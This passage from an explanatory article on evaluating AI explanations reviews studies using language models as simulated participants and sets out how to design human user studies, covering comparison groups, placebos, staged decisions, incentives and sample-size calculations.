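| Lines in the explanation | 2 to 10 | About 1 second per line |
| Terms in each line's outcome | 2 to 5 | About 2 seconds per term |
| Newly defined concepts | 1 to 5 | About 6 seconds per concept |
| Repetitions of a condition | 2 to 5 | No significant effect |

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they think participants handled harder explanations by taking longer. Under a strict time limit, people should make more mistakes instead, as the simulated user with limited attention did. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that differences in time pressure could explain why earlier studies of forward simulation found different effects of explanation length. In one of those studies, from 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found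 that people predicted a model's apartment prices better when the model used two features instead of eight.

The experiments by Lage and colleagues also suggest that not everything depends on the task. The what-if questions were harder than the others, but the same kinds of complexity slowed people down in all three tasks and both settings. A designer who wants to save readers' time could therefore apply some advice everywhere, such as avoiding new concepts. This is compatible with the results on faithfulness and robustness, because all three tasks made similar demands on the reader, who had to follow the same written rules, and no explanation left out anything the reader needed. A longer explanation takes more time to read whatever its purpose, but which parts can be left out depends on the purpose.

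The number of items in an explanation is also a poor measure of the effort it takes. Lage and colleagues found that people took 8 to 13 seconds longer per question when an explanation gave a recurring combination of conditions a name and then used that name than when it spelled the combination out. They had expected the names to save time.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, found something similar with a program that moves through a maze. Participants' questions came with either a complete decision tree of the program's moves or a tree that listed only the differences from a simple strategy they had memorised and otherwise indicated that the program did the same. When the complete tree was the same size or smaller, people were generally either faster with it or found it easier. Even when it had about twice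 as many end points as the other, it was no worse. The sparsity formula would count the reading saved by the shorter explanation but not the effort of recalling the memorised strategy that people needed in order to use it.

All these results come from people who could already cope with the explanations. Lage and colleagues kept 367 of 900 recruits after practice questions, Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of 87, and 131 people failed the checks in the alien study. The experiments therefore left out many of the readers for whom length or clutter might matter most.

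### A simulated user that forgets

Later evidence gives less support to brevity. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two formats for explaining a whole model, a list of weights and a decision tree of rules. The lists had three or six weights, and the trees were two or three levels deep. Faithfulness was kept fixed, with every explanation agreeing with the model on 90% of the cases shown. Among 340 participants, length made no significant difference to accuracy. Even the longer explanations were fairly short, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from cutting twenty features to three.

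The better format depended on the model being explained as well as the task, as it did with the simulated users of 2024. One model classified mushrooms and the other wines, but participants saw only the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2". With the explanation on the screen, people predicted the mushroom model's output correctly 78.7% of the time with rules and 65.6% with weights. When they had to predict the wine model's output from memory, they scored 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with rules. Weights were also better on the wine data for choosing a change that would alter the model's answer (43.6% against 26.8%), while on the mushroom data the formats didn't differ significantly on that task. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the models, because the wine data follow roughly straight lines, which weights describe well, and the mushroom data don't.

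They also built a more lifelike simulated user. They first asked 24 students to think aloud. With rules, students traced the tree from the top, one threshold at a time. With weights, some multiplied and added roughly, while others looked only at which measurements were high and which way each one pushed the answer. When the task was to change the model's answer, some just repeated a change that they had made in an earlier question. The simulated user can adopt any of seven such strategies, and it sometimes forgets a weight or a threshold. It chooses the strategy $s$ with the highest value

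$$V(s)=U(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[T(s)],$$

where $U$ is the chance of success, $T$ is the time the strategy takes and $\gamma$ is how much this person minds spending time. A person with a high $\gamma$ considers fewer features. The formula therefore produces limited attention as a choice, whereas XAIsim2real imposes it by deleting all but two weights.

This model reproduced the pattern of people's average accuracy closely in forward simulation (a correlation of 0.91) and less closely on the what-if task (0.72). It mostly matched individual answers better than simple machine learning models did, although a plain decision tree did slightly better for rules about mushrooms once the comparison penalised models for extra adjustable settings. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues had tuned the model to each participant's answers, so the match shows only that it can describe people who have already taken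 the test. To choose explanations before recruiting anyone, a researcher needs a simulated user that can predict the answers of people whose data were not used to tune it.

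## Can language models stand in for study participants?

Bin Rawshan and colleagues had to fit their simulated user to people's answers before it could imitate those people. A language model can skip this step because it has already learned from a large amount of human writing. Unlike a decision tree or other trained simulator, it can also read the same instructions, case and explanation as a participant and answer in words.

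*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) asked 14 language models to pretend to be participants in user studies. In one task, they had to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The first version of the prompt listed the features, gave five people with their correct labels, and described a new person. The second added an AI's prediction and a LIME explanation, while the third instead added the prediction and the two most similar people in the AI's training data. The language models reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers collected 416 answers per version and compared accuracy across the versions.

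*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the idea. Seven models repeated a human experiment on causal and counterfactual explanations of an app's predictions about whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results depended on the model and whether it could see its earlier answers. People learn during a session, whereas a model that gets each question separately can learn only from examples in the prompt.

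Bombassei De Bona and colleagues distinguished between a language model giving the same ratings as people and reaching the same conclusion about which explanation is better. A researcher choosing among candidate explanations needs the second, which is easier to achieve.

### Why a ranking can survive wrong scores

Two badly calibrated thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer. Kenny and colleagues apply this reasoning to explanations. Let $\mu_H(\xi)$ be people's average score with explanation $\xi$, $\mu_M(\xi)$ the language model's, and $\epsilon(\xi)$ the difference:

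$$\mu_M(\xi)=\mu_H(\xi)+\epsilon(\xi).$$

If people do better with explanation $i$ than with explanation $j$, the language model is certain to rank them the same way when

$$|\epsilon(\xi_i)-\epsilon(\xi_j)|<|\mu_H(\xi_i)-\mu_H(\xi_j)|.$$

A language model can make large errors in predicting people's scores and still rank two types of explanation correctly, as long as its errors for the two differ by less than the gap between people's scores. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues (2024), people learned to judge blood alcohol levels and got 63.6% of new cases right after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. If a language model scored 20 points higher than people with counterfactual explanations and 21 points higher with causal ones, its scores would be 83.6% and 82.4%, in the right order. If the second error were 23 points, the causal explanations would score 84.4%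 and wrongly rank first.

A researcher can't check this condition in advance, because the study is meant to find the human gap. Kenny and colleagues looked at 26 pairs of conditions from the human studies and found that more of the language models agreed with people when the human gap was larger (a correlation of 0.54). They therefore expect rankings to be most reliable when the explanations are very different in kind. Comparing two feature attributions that look alike to a reader is riskier.

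Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, show how a good ranking can hide this problem. They used a human study in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied far more on answers that sounded confident. For college mathematics, they relied on strongly worded answers 90.1% of the time and weakly worded ones 14.6%. The subject of the question changed these rates by at most about ten points.

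The language model Qwen 72B put the 15 combinations of subject and wording in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But its reliance rates were wrong by 30.9 points on average, and its estimates of the differences between subjects were wrong by 19.6. Assuming no differences between subjects would have been wrong by only 4.6. The obvious effect of wording can account for most of the agreement in ranking, so the high correlation would not help a researcher who wanted to know about subjects. Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so newer ones may do better.

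### Five purposes, each with its own measure

Kenny and colleagues define a measure for each of five purposes an explanation can serve, and they adapted one human study for each purpose. The measures work for both people and language models.

The table shows how well the language models' rankings matched the human results. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The last column gives the number of models whose 95% interval was entirely above zero.

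| Purpose | Measure | Average rank correlation | Clearly positive, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | How well the AI performs after a person has used the explanation to change it | 0.57 | 5 |
| Teaching people | How well the person does alone on new cases | 0.71 | 11 |
| Calibrating reliance | How well the person and the AI do together | 0.67 | 8 |
| Recommending actions | Whether the person follows the advice, multiplied by the benefit | 0.51 | 14 |
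| Engagement | How much the person uses the system | 0.76 | 13 |

The first three rows are weaker evidence than they look because each of those studies compared only three conditions, so a random order would correlate positively with the human order half the time. A correlation of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions have swapped places, which can put the wrong explanation first. Eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly for teaching, six for improving a model and four for reliance, compared with the two or three expected by chance for each. The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human order, although some of the differences between conditions in the human results were small.

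Agreement between language models and people was least certain for improving a model. In the original study (Bhattacharya et al., 2024), 70 healthcare professionals adjusted the training data of a diabetes classifier and did best with a display that explained both the data and the model. The language models had five attempts each, with a screenshot of the data in conditions that called for one. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which matched people exactly on teaching and reliance, scored −0.5 on this task.

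Kenny and colleagues had a language model review 420 of the responses, and it flagged 21% as contradicting numbers in the prompt. Small differences in the results also meant little. Of the 40 reviewed attempts that set a new best score, 19 did so by classifying one more of 116 patients correctly.

The reliance result has a different weakness. Participants in the control condition saw no AI prediction, so an improvement over the control could come from the prediction instead of the explanation. For teaching, Kenny and colleagues sensibly replaced blood alcohol with an invented set of five features, because a language model may know the alcohol formula. But they therefore compared people's ranking on one task with the models' ranking on another.

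All 14 models got a positive result on the test for recommending actions, which was easier. The models played rejected loan applicants and rated how willing they were to carry out plans that would get the loan approved. Like the people in the original study, they were less willing when a plan demanded bigger changes. This general tendency doesn't show that the models could rank different types of explanation. The full measure multiplies willingness by benefit, so a plan scores zero if nobody follows it or it doesn't help, but this test held benefit constant. The engagement test also relied on stated intentions, namely how likely someone was to see a recommended film.

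GPT-5 mini had the highest overall agreement, at 0.88, ahead of the newer GPT-5.5 (0.71) and Claude 4.8 Opus (0.61), so a researcher can't just pick the most capable model. Asking the same model more often doesn't solve the problem either, because repetition removes only random variation. With 100 samples, a model's ranking agreed with its own full-data ranking on 93.4% of pairs, but if the model consistently responds to one type of explanation differently from people, more answers won't correct the difference.

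### Answering without the explanation

A language model can also get the right answer while ignoring the explanation under test. This problem appeared in *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of concept-based explanations. Such explanations describe what a model has detected in terms of broader ideas, such as a group of words about dentistry that counts towards the label "dentist".

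ConSim is a form of forward simulation in three phases. The language model first reads a description of the task and, in some versions, an explanation of the classifier as a whole. It is then given 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with an explanation of each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. These come without explanations, which could reveal the classifier's predictions.

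Three language models ranked the explanation methods in much the same order, and all put the same method first. No people took part, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank the methods similarly. They also found that explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when the classes had their real names.

In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examined why. The researchers removed the explanations, the example texts and the classifier's predictions, leaving only the task description and the class names. On several datasets, the language models still predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time.

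The classifier had mislabeled half of the texts, so always giving the true label would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, a language model had to make the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the mislabeled texts. Presumably the same texts confuse both.

Adding the explanations back changed few of the language model's answers. For one classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a good explanation associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". A poor one listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the label. The language model's average score was 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

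These results could mean that the language models ignored the explanations or that the explanations gave them little new information. Either way, the scores are weak evidence about which explanation would help a person who knows less.

ConSim addressed this by hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". The language model then had to work out what each class meant, and explanations helped it more. But hiding the names created another shortcut. The 2026 researchers invented an explanation that only attached the word "surgeon" to Class_0. It beat every genuine method, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier reached its decisions.

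They recommend including this label-leaking explanation in every test with hidden names, as a warning sign. If it wins, explanations may be ranking highly because they give away the labels. They also recommend using several language models, including more of the classifier's errors, and choosing new or difficult tasks that can't be solved with general knowledge. Explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

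The language models in that study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models may make better use of explanations, but they also know more and so need them less. Kenny and colleagues ran into this problem in a second reliance task, identifying a person's profession from a biography. The language models did so well without help that the researchers left the task out of their main results.

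### Well-written explanations of energy forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether well-written explanations are useful, in five experiments with a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned SHAP values into short written explanations, using a method whose output had earlier scored above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two language models then acted as readers in place of people and made all 2,730 judgements.

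| Task | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Learn from five earlier forecasts, then judge a new one | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Notice that a forecast is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four differences was statistically significant. The placebo explanation, which described a different week, scored 45.8%. In the last task, the researchers corrupted the inputs, for example by making past winter consumption look far too low. The written explanations described the resulting forecasts as if they made sense, and the readers caught half as many of these faulty forecasts. On normal forecasts, the text slightly increased the share that readers correctly called reliable, from 95.0% to 98.3%,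 though this could be due to chance.

Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. The evidence for this is weaker. In the placebo experiment, average confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 to 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the placebo, but the placebo's effect just missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, adding the text to the SHAP values and the model's error statistics did not significantly raise confidence.

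The text could still be useful to people, even though it improved the simulated readers' accuracy only slightly. Those readers already had the SHAP values that the text put into words, and a language model can read a column of signed numbers, whereas the text was meant for people who can't. But Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be even worse with human readers, because fluent writing may persuade them more easily. Only a study with people can show which of these effects is stronger.

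### The same task for people and language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, collected judgements from both people and language models. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version. For example, the question might change from whether a cheetah could outrun a car to whether it could outrun a sports car. They made their predictions first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and then with it.

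The explanations raised the 28 people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. They raised a strong language model's accuracy by about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 30. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the language models also judged explanations from two other systems, but the difference is very large. On the questions that people answered, the language model matched their predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

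People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, much more than their accuracy did. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the new question. A researcher who tested these explanations only on language models would have expected a large benefit and could have missed this risk.

### What simulations can screen out

Simulations are particularly unreliable when something has no effect on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The best model reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. An improvement in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help people.

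A large difference between two explanations is more informative, provided that the task is new to the language models and they do clearly worse without any explanation. If several models from different companies then do far worse with the same candidate than with the others, a researcher can reasonably leave it out of the user study. Simulations can also expose a faulty test before anyone recruits participants, for instance when a placebo does as well as the real explanation or the models can guess the label without either. As in the energy study, they can also find inputs where an explanation might make a bad prediction look reasonable. Designers can then fix the explanation before it misleads people, though they still need people to check that the fix works.

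Researchers need human participants to compare explanations that perform similarly, and to estimate how much an explanation helps. Simulations can make such a study cheaper if researchers correct them with human data. Suppose simulated users gain 20 points from an explanation across 1,000 cases. Researchers also test people on a random 100 of those cases, where people gain 4 points and the simulated users gain 19. The simulation is 15 points too high there, so the corrected estimate for all the cases is 5. Hullman and colleagues explain that this kind of adjustment can give valid results even when the simulation is biased, under assumptions that researchers have to state and defend. The better the simulated answers track the human ones, the fewer participants the study needs. If they track them poorly, it will need almost as many as it would without the simulation.

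## How is a user study built to show what an explanation adds?

Suppose the bank wants to know whether feature attributions help its loan officers decide better. It could ask officers to judge past applications with known outcomes and show the attributions to a random half of the officers. Comparing the two groups' average payoffs would then measure what Guo and colleagues call the behavioural value. Random assignment matters because officers who chose to use the attributions might already have been better or worse at the job than those who didn't.

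### Comparison groups

The result depends on what the comparison group sees. A full study could have five groups. One would work without AI, one would see only the AI's prediction, and the other three would see the prediction plus an explanation, a placebo explanation or a confidence score, respectively.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Prediction against no AI | What the prediction adds |
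| Explanation against prediction | What showing the explanation adds, for whatever reason |
| Placebo against prediction | What the mere presence of an explanation adds |
| Explanation against placebo | What the explanation's content adds |
| Explanation against confidence score | Whether the explanation is better than a single number |

Comparing people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see neither can make the explanation look far more useful than it is. In Lai and Tan's hotel review study, people gained 21 points when they saw a prediction and a heatmap, but the prediction alone produced about half of that gain.

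Studies often leave out a comparison group they need. Rong and colleagues point out that if a study compares only different explanations, one will always do best, even if none is better than no explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, object to comparing a new explanation only with no explanation, because they expect almost any explanation to do better. They taught chess tactics to online workers and gave one group explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A placebo group read "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the program had just recommended the move.

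An empty sentence is a harmless placebo, but it may be less convincing than a real explanation. Lai and Tan highlighted random words instead, and Lukassen and colleagues used the explanation of a different week's forecast. These placebos look like real explanations, but they can also mislead people. If they do, comparing the real explanation with the placebo exaggerates how much the real content helps.

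Researchers can't assume a standard size for the placebo effect. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes an earlier study in which placebo explanations made people agree with the AI much more often. In another study it describes, they made a moderation decision seem less biased, but only when a human, not an AI, had made it. A survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), cites a study in which a meaningless number led even AI experts to trust the system too much.

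### All at once or in stages

In a between-subjects design, each officer sees only one condition. Some officers are better than others, and chance may put more of the better ones in one group, so the study needs many officers.

A staged design needs fewer participants because each person answers at every stage, so differences in skill cancel out. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles with a missing panel. The students chose an answer alone, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of each step. Accuracy rose after students saw the AI's answer, and confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

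Stages also help researchers tell reliance from coincidence. An officer who rejects an application that the AI also rejects may have followed the AI or may have reached the same decision alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times, and 20 of them asked for a decision before showing the AI's advice. Researchers can then look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, and count how often people switched to a correct AI prediction or kept their own correct answer. Recording the first answer also lets researchers calculate how well an ideal agent would do by combining that answer with the AI's (*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, 2024).

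But people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own. Those eight changed just 70 of their 10,560 assessments, equal to about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI.

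When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw everything at once reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it in stages. On the findings that radiologists disagree about least, the first group was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The groups were small, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a staged study can underestimate both the benefit and the harm of an AI's advice.

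A more recent study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), shows that people in a staged design may also skip the explanation. The researchers analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants spent about 46% less time on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first. One explanation contained a hidden instruction, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. In that case, the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice.

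In a staged design, the explanation also comes last, so its effect is mixed with the effect of another chance to think. A control group could get the same extra chance with no new information. If the bank plans to show its officers everything on one screen, the main study should do the same, and a smaller staged study could help explain the result.

### What participants need to know

A loan officer can make a good decision by following a prediction that turns out to be wrong. If 95% of similar applicants repay, it may be right to approve the loan even if this applicant later defaults. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the study gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Participants have to know the possible actions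 and states, how the study scores each action in each state, and how likely each state is. Researchers can give the probabilities for each case, or give the overall rate and enough solved examples to show how the other information about a case changes them.

Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that each mistake costs them 50 cents. They don't know how often flights run late, and the instructions are vague about what the AI's "confidence" refers to. People who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often than people who don't, so the imagined researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But nobody could have calculated the chance of a delay from this information, so there is no best decision to compare theirs with.

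The scoring rule matters too. Hullman and colleagues give another version of the flight task with these payoffs in dollars:

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | +0.80 |

With these payoffs, booking is the better choice only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. If both mistakes are penalized equally, the limit is 50%. A participant who sees a 40% chance of delay should refuse the flight under the first rule and book it under the second. Researchers who pay people by one rule and judge them by the other will count sensible choices as errors.

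Once participants have enough information, researchers can look for the source of a poor decision. A loan officer may misunderstand the task, misjudge how many applicants default, misread the attribution, give it too much or too little weight, or judge the risk correctly but still choose the wrong action. Asking officers for a risk estimate as well as a decision helps to identify this last error.

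Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants in at least one group enough information, and only seven used the same scoring rule for payment and evaluation throughout. The problem persisted in a later study, where Cohen and colleagues told their students that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. This figure combined 87.9% for one model with 62.5% for another, so it was wrong for both.

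A randomised comparison is still useful when participants lack information. If officers with attributions earn more than officers without them, the attributions caused the improvement, even if nobody told either group the default rate. But the researchers can't conclude that the officers without attributions decided badly or relied on the AI too much.

### Practice and pay

Participants usually practise first, and researchers check that they have understood the task. Fogliato and colleagues gave their radiologists ten questions about the instructions and let them correct their answers until all were right, which kept everyone in the study. Excluding people who fail is quicker but can leave an unusual group. Spillner and colleagues planned to use their hidden instruction to remove careless participants, but found that people who spent under two seconds on their final decision were right at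 least as often as those who took longer. The check had therefore mainly shown who read the explanation in full.

Researchers must also decide whether people will have the explanation during the test. Shymanski and colleagues explained moves only during practice, so their test measured what people had learned. Loan officers would see an attribution with every application, so a study for the bank should show one with every test case.

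Payment affects how hard people try. Participants who get a fixed fee earn the most per hour by finishing quickly, which they can do by copying the AI's answers. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online workers. Of the 88 that described their payment structure, 47 combined a fixed fee with a bonus.

A bonus can also discourage effort. In their pilot, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus for each puzzle solved without an error, and people stopped trying after their first mistake. The researchers then changed the rule so that each mistake took 20% off the bonus for that puzzle. Cohen and colleagues paid students 10 shekels per correct answer, with a minimum of 20 shekels.

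### The AI's accuracy and people's decisions

A group whose AI is right more often than another's may do better regardless of the explanations. In a second study, with 100 students in five groups, Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten in every group that had an AI. The groups still weren't fully comparable, because a language model supplied the predictions for the written explanations and a different model supplied those for the heatmaps.

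The level of accuracy matters as well as its consistency. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $A$ the agreement rate (how often people accept a correct prediction) and $R$ the recovery rate (how often they find the right answer when the prediction is wrong). People's accuracy is then

$$qA+(1-q)R.$$

Here are two invented explanations:

| | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
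|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 90% | 20% | 62% | 83% |
| Explanation 2 | 70% | 50% | 62% | 68% |

A study with a 60% accurate AI would find that people are equally accurate with either explanation, even though the first makes them accept most predictions and the second makes them more critical. If the study reports both rates, the bank can estimate the result for its own model, provided that officers would respond the same way to an AI that makes fewer mistakes. They may not, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

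Accuracy is a poor measure of decision quality when some mistakes are worse than others. A loan default may cost the bank more than turning away a good customer, so the study should score decisions by their payoff, as the fraud researchers did when they measured lost revenue.

Time is worth recording because an explanation that saves officers ten minutes per file may be useful even if their decisions don't improve. Researchers need a rule for handling interruptions. Fogliato and colleagues, for example, left out images on which someone had spent more than 15 minutes. Confidence is most informative when reported alongside accuracy, since an explanation that raises only confidence may make people less likely to question a wrong prediction.

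### Testing whether the best explanation depends on the task

A study of one task can show which explanation is better for that task. To show that the better explanation depends on the task, researchers need at least two explanations and two tasks, with a group of participants for each combination. For example, some participants could play rejected applicants choosing a change that would win approval, while others play compliance officers judging whether the model used a forbidden feature.

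| | Applicant's task | Compliance officer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 70% correct | 60% correct |
| Feature attribution | 65% correct | 65% correct |
| Lead of the counterfactual | +5 points | −5 points |

Averaged over the two tasks, both explanations score 65%, so combining the tasks would make the choice between them seem not to matter. The interaction measures how much one explanation's advantage over the other depends on the task. Here it is the advantage on one task minus the advantage on the other, $5-(-5)=10$ points.

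Researchers sometimes skip this calculation and conclude that the task matters because they found a significant difference on one task but not on the other. Suppose each group has 36 people and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. A 10-point lead is then significant (p < 0.01), while a 6-point lead isn't (p = 0.09). But the two leads differ by only 4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.4).

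A significant interaction can appear even when the same explanation is best for both tasks. The counterfactual might lead by 20 points on one task and by 10 on the other. An interaction can also appear because one task is so easy that everyone scores close to 100%, which leaves no room for a lead. To prove that the best explanation depends on the task, researchers have to show that each explanation leads on one of the tasks.

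### How many people?

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, which is called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For a difference of $\delta$ points between two groups, when people's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each group needs about

$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a spread of 15 points and a difference of 10, $n$ is 35.3, so the study needs 36 people per group, or 72 in all.

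An interaction is harder to detect because it combines the random errors of four averages instead of two. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, so a 10-point interaction needs 71 people in each of four groups, or 284 in all. A 5-point interaction needs 1,132 in all.

Proving the reversal in the table would take more people than detecting the interaction. Each lead is only 5 points, so each group needs 142 people, or 568 in all. Even then, each of the two tests has an 80% chance of detecting its lead, so the chance that both do is 64%.

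These are numbers of people, not answers. Twenty answers from one officer provide less information than one answer from each of twenty officers, because a careful officer tends to be careful throughout. Spillner and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which accounts for differences between people and between cases. Asking each person more questions still helps, up to a point, because it reduces the effect of luck on their score. If people are right about 65% of the time, luck alone produces a spread of nearly 11 percentage points in scores on a 20-question test. With 80 questions, the two-group study would need about 22 people per group instead of 36.

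*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to 2022 and found that most gave no reason for their sample size. Practice in 2026 is mixed. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated in advance that it needed 53 people in each of six groups to detect a medium-sized effect. Cohen and colleagues made no such calculation and had 20 people per group. With the 15-point spread assumed here, groups of 20 give at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is a difference of at least 13 points or an interaction of at least 19.

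### False alarms and missed effects

Five groups can be compared in ten pairs. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. The chance is somewhat lower here because the pairs share groups, but still far above 5%.

Cohen and colleagues used the Holm correction, a common remedy for multiple comparisons. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first counts as significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025. Such corrections make real effects harder to detect. At the strictest level for ten tests, the two-group comparison would need 60 people per group instead of 36. Choosing one or two comparisons in advance, such as explanation against prediction and explanation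 against placebo, requires fewer participants.

Readers can check that choice if the researchers pre-register the study, which means publishing the plan before they collect data. Rong and colleagues recommend that the plan include the hypotheses, the measures, the rules for excluding people and the sample size. Fixing the sample size in advance prevents researchers from stopping as soon as a result looks good. Someone who checks the data at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI evaluations, covers early stopping, multiple comparisons and the smallest effect a study could detect. Researchers can still explore unexpected results, as Spillner and colleagues did, if they say they are exploring.

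An explanation may have made a difference even if the result isn't significant. Suppose 36 officers with attributions score 5 points higher on average than 36 without them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +12 points. The attributions may have lowered scores slightly or raised them a lot.

Before researchers can argue that an explanation has no meaningful effect, they have to decide how small an effect they would ignore. Lukassen and colleagues chose roughly 5 percentage points in either direction, and required a 95% probability that the true effect lay within that range. When they compared a forecast alone with one accompanied by SHAP values, error statistics and a written explanation, the probability was only 34.8%, so their failure to find a significant improvement did not show that there was none. If the true effect were zero, the bank would need about 155 officers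 per group for an 80% chance of ruling out effects larger than 5 points.

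## What goes wrong when the test differs from the real decision?

A study with enough participants and the right comparison groups can still mislead if participants face a different decision from the one the explanation will support at work. Two studies of reviewing online payments for fraud illustrate this. Both used the same three professional analysts, the same retailer's fraud model and the same three explanation methods. Between the two studies, the researchers changed the share of fraudulent payments, the analysts' options and the measure of success.

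### When half the payments are fraudulent

The model gives every payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approves most payments that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, where the model is least certain, using details such as the shipping address and the card's history.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked the analysts to approve or decline past payments in three stages. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the score, and finally an explanation listing the six features that most influenced the score. The researchers picked the payments so that about half were fraudulent.

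| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Accuracy if 15% were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 77.0% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 72.1% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 80.5% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 78.1% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 79.5% |

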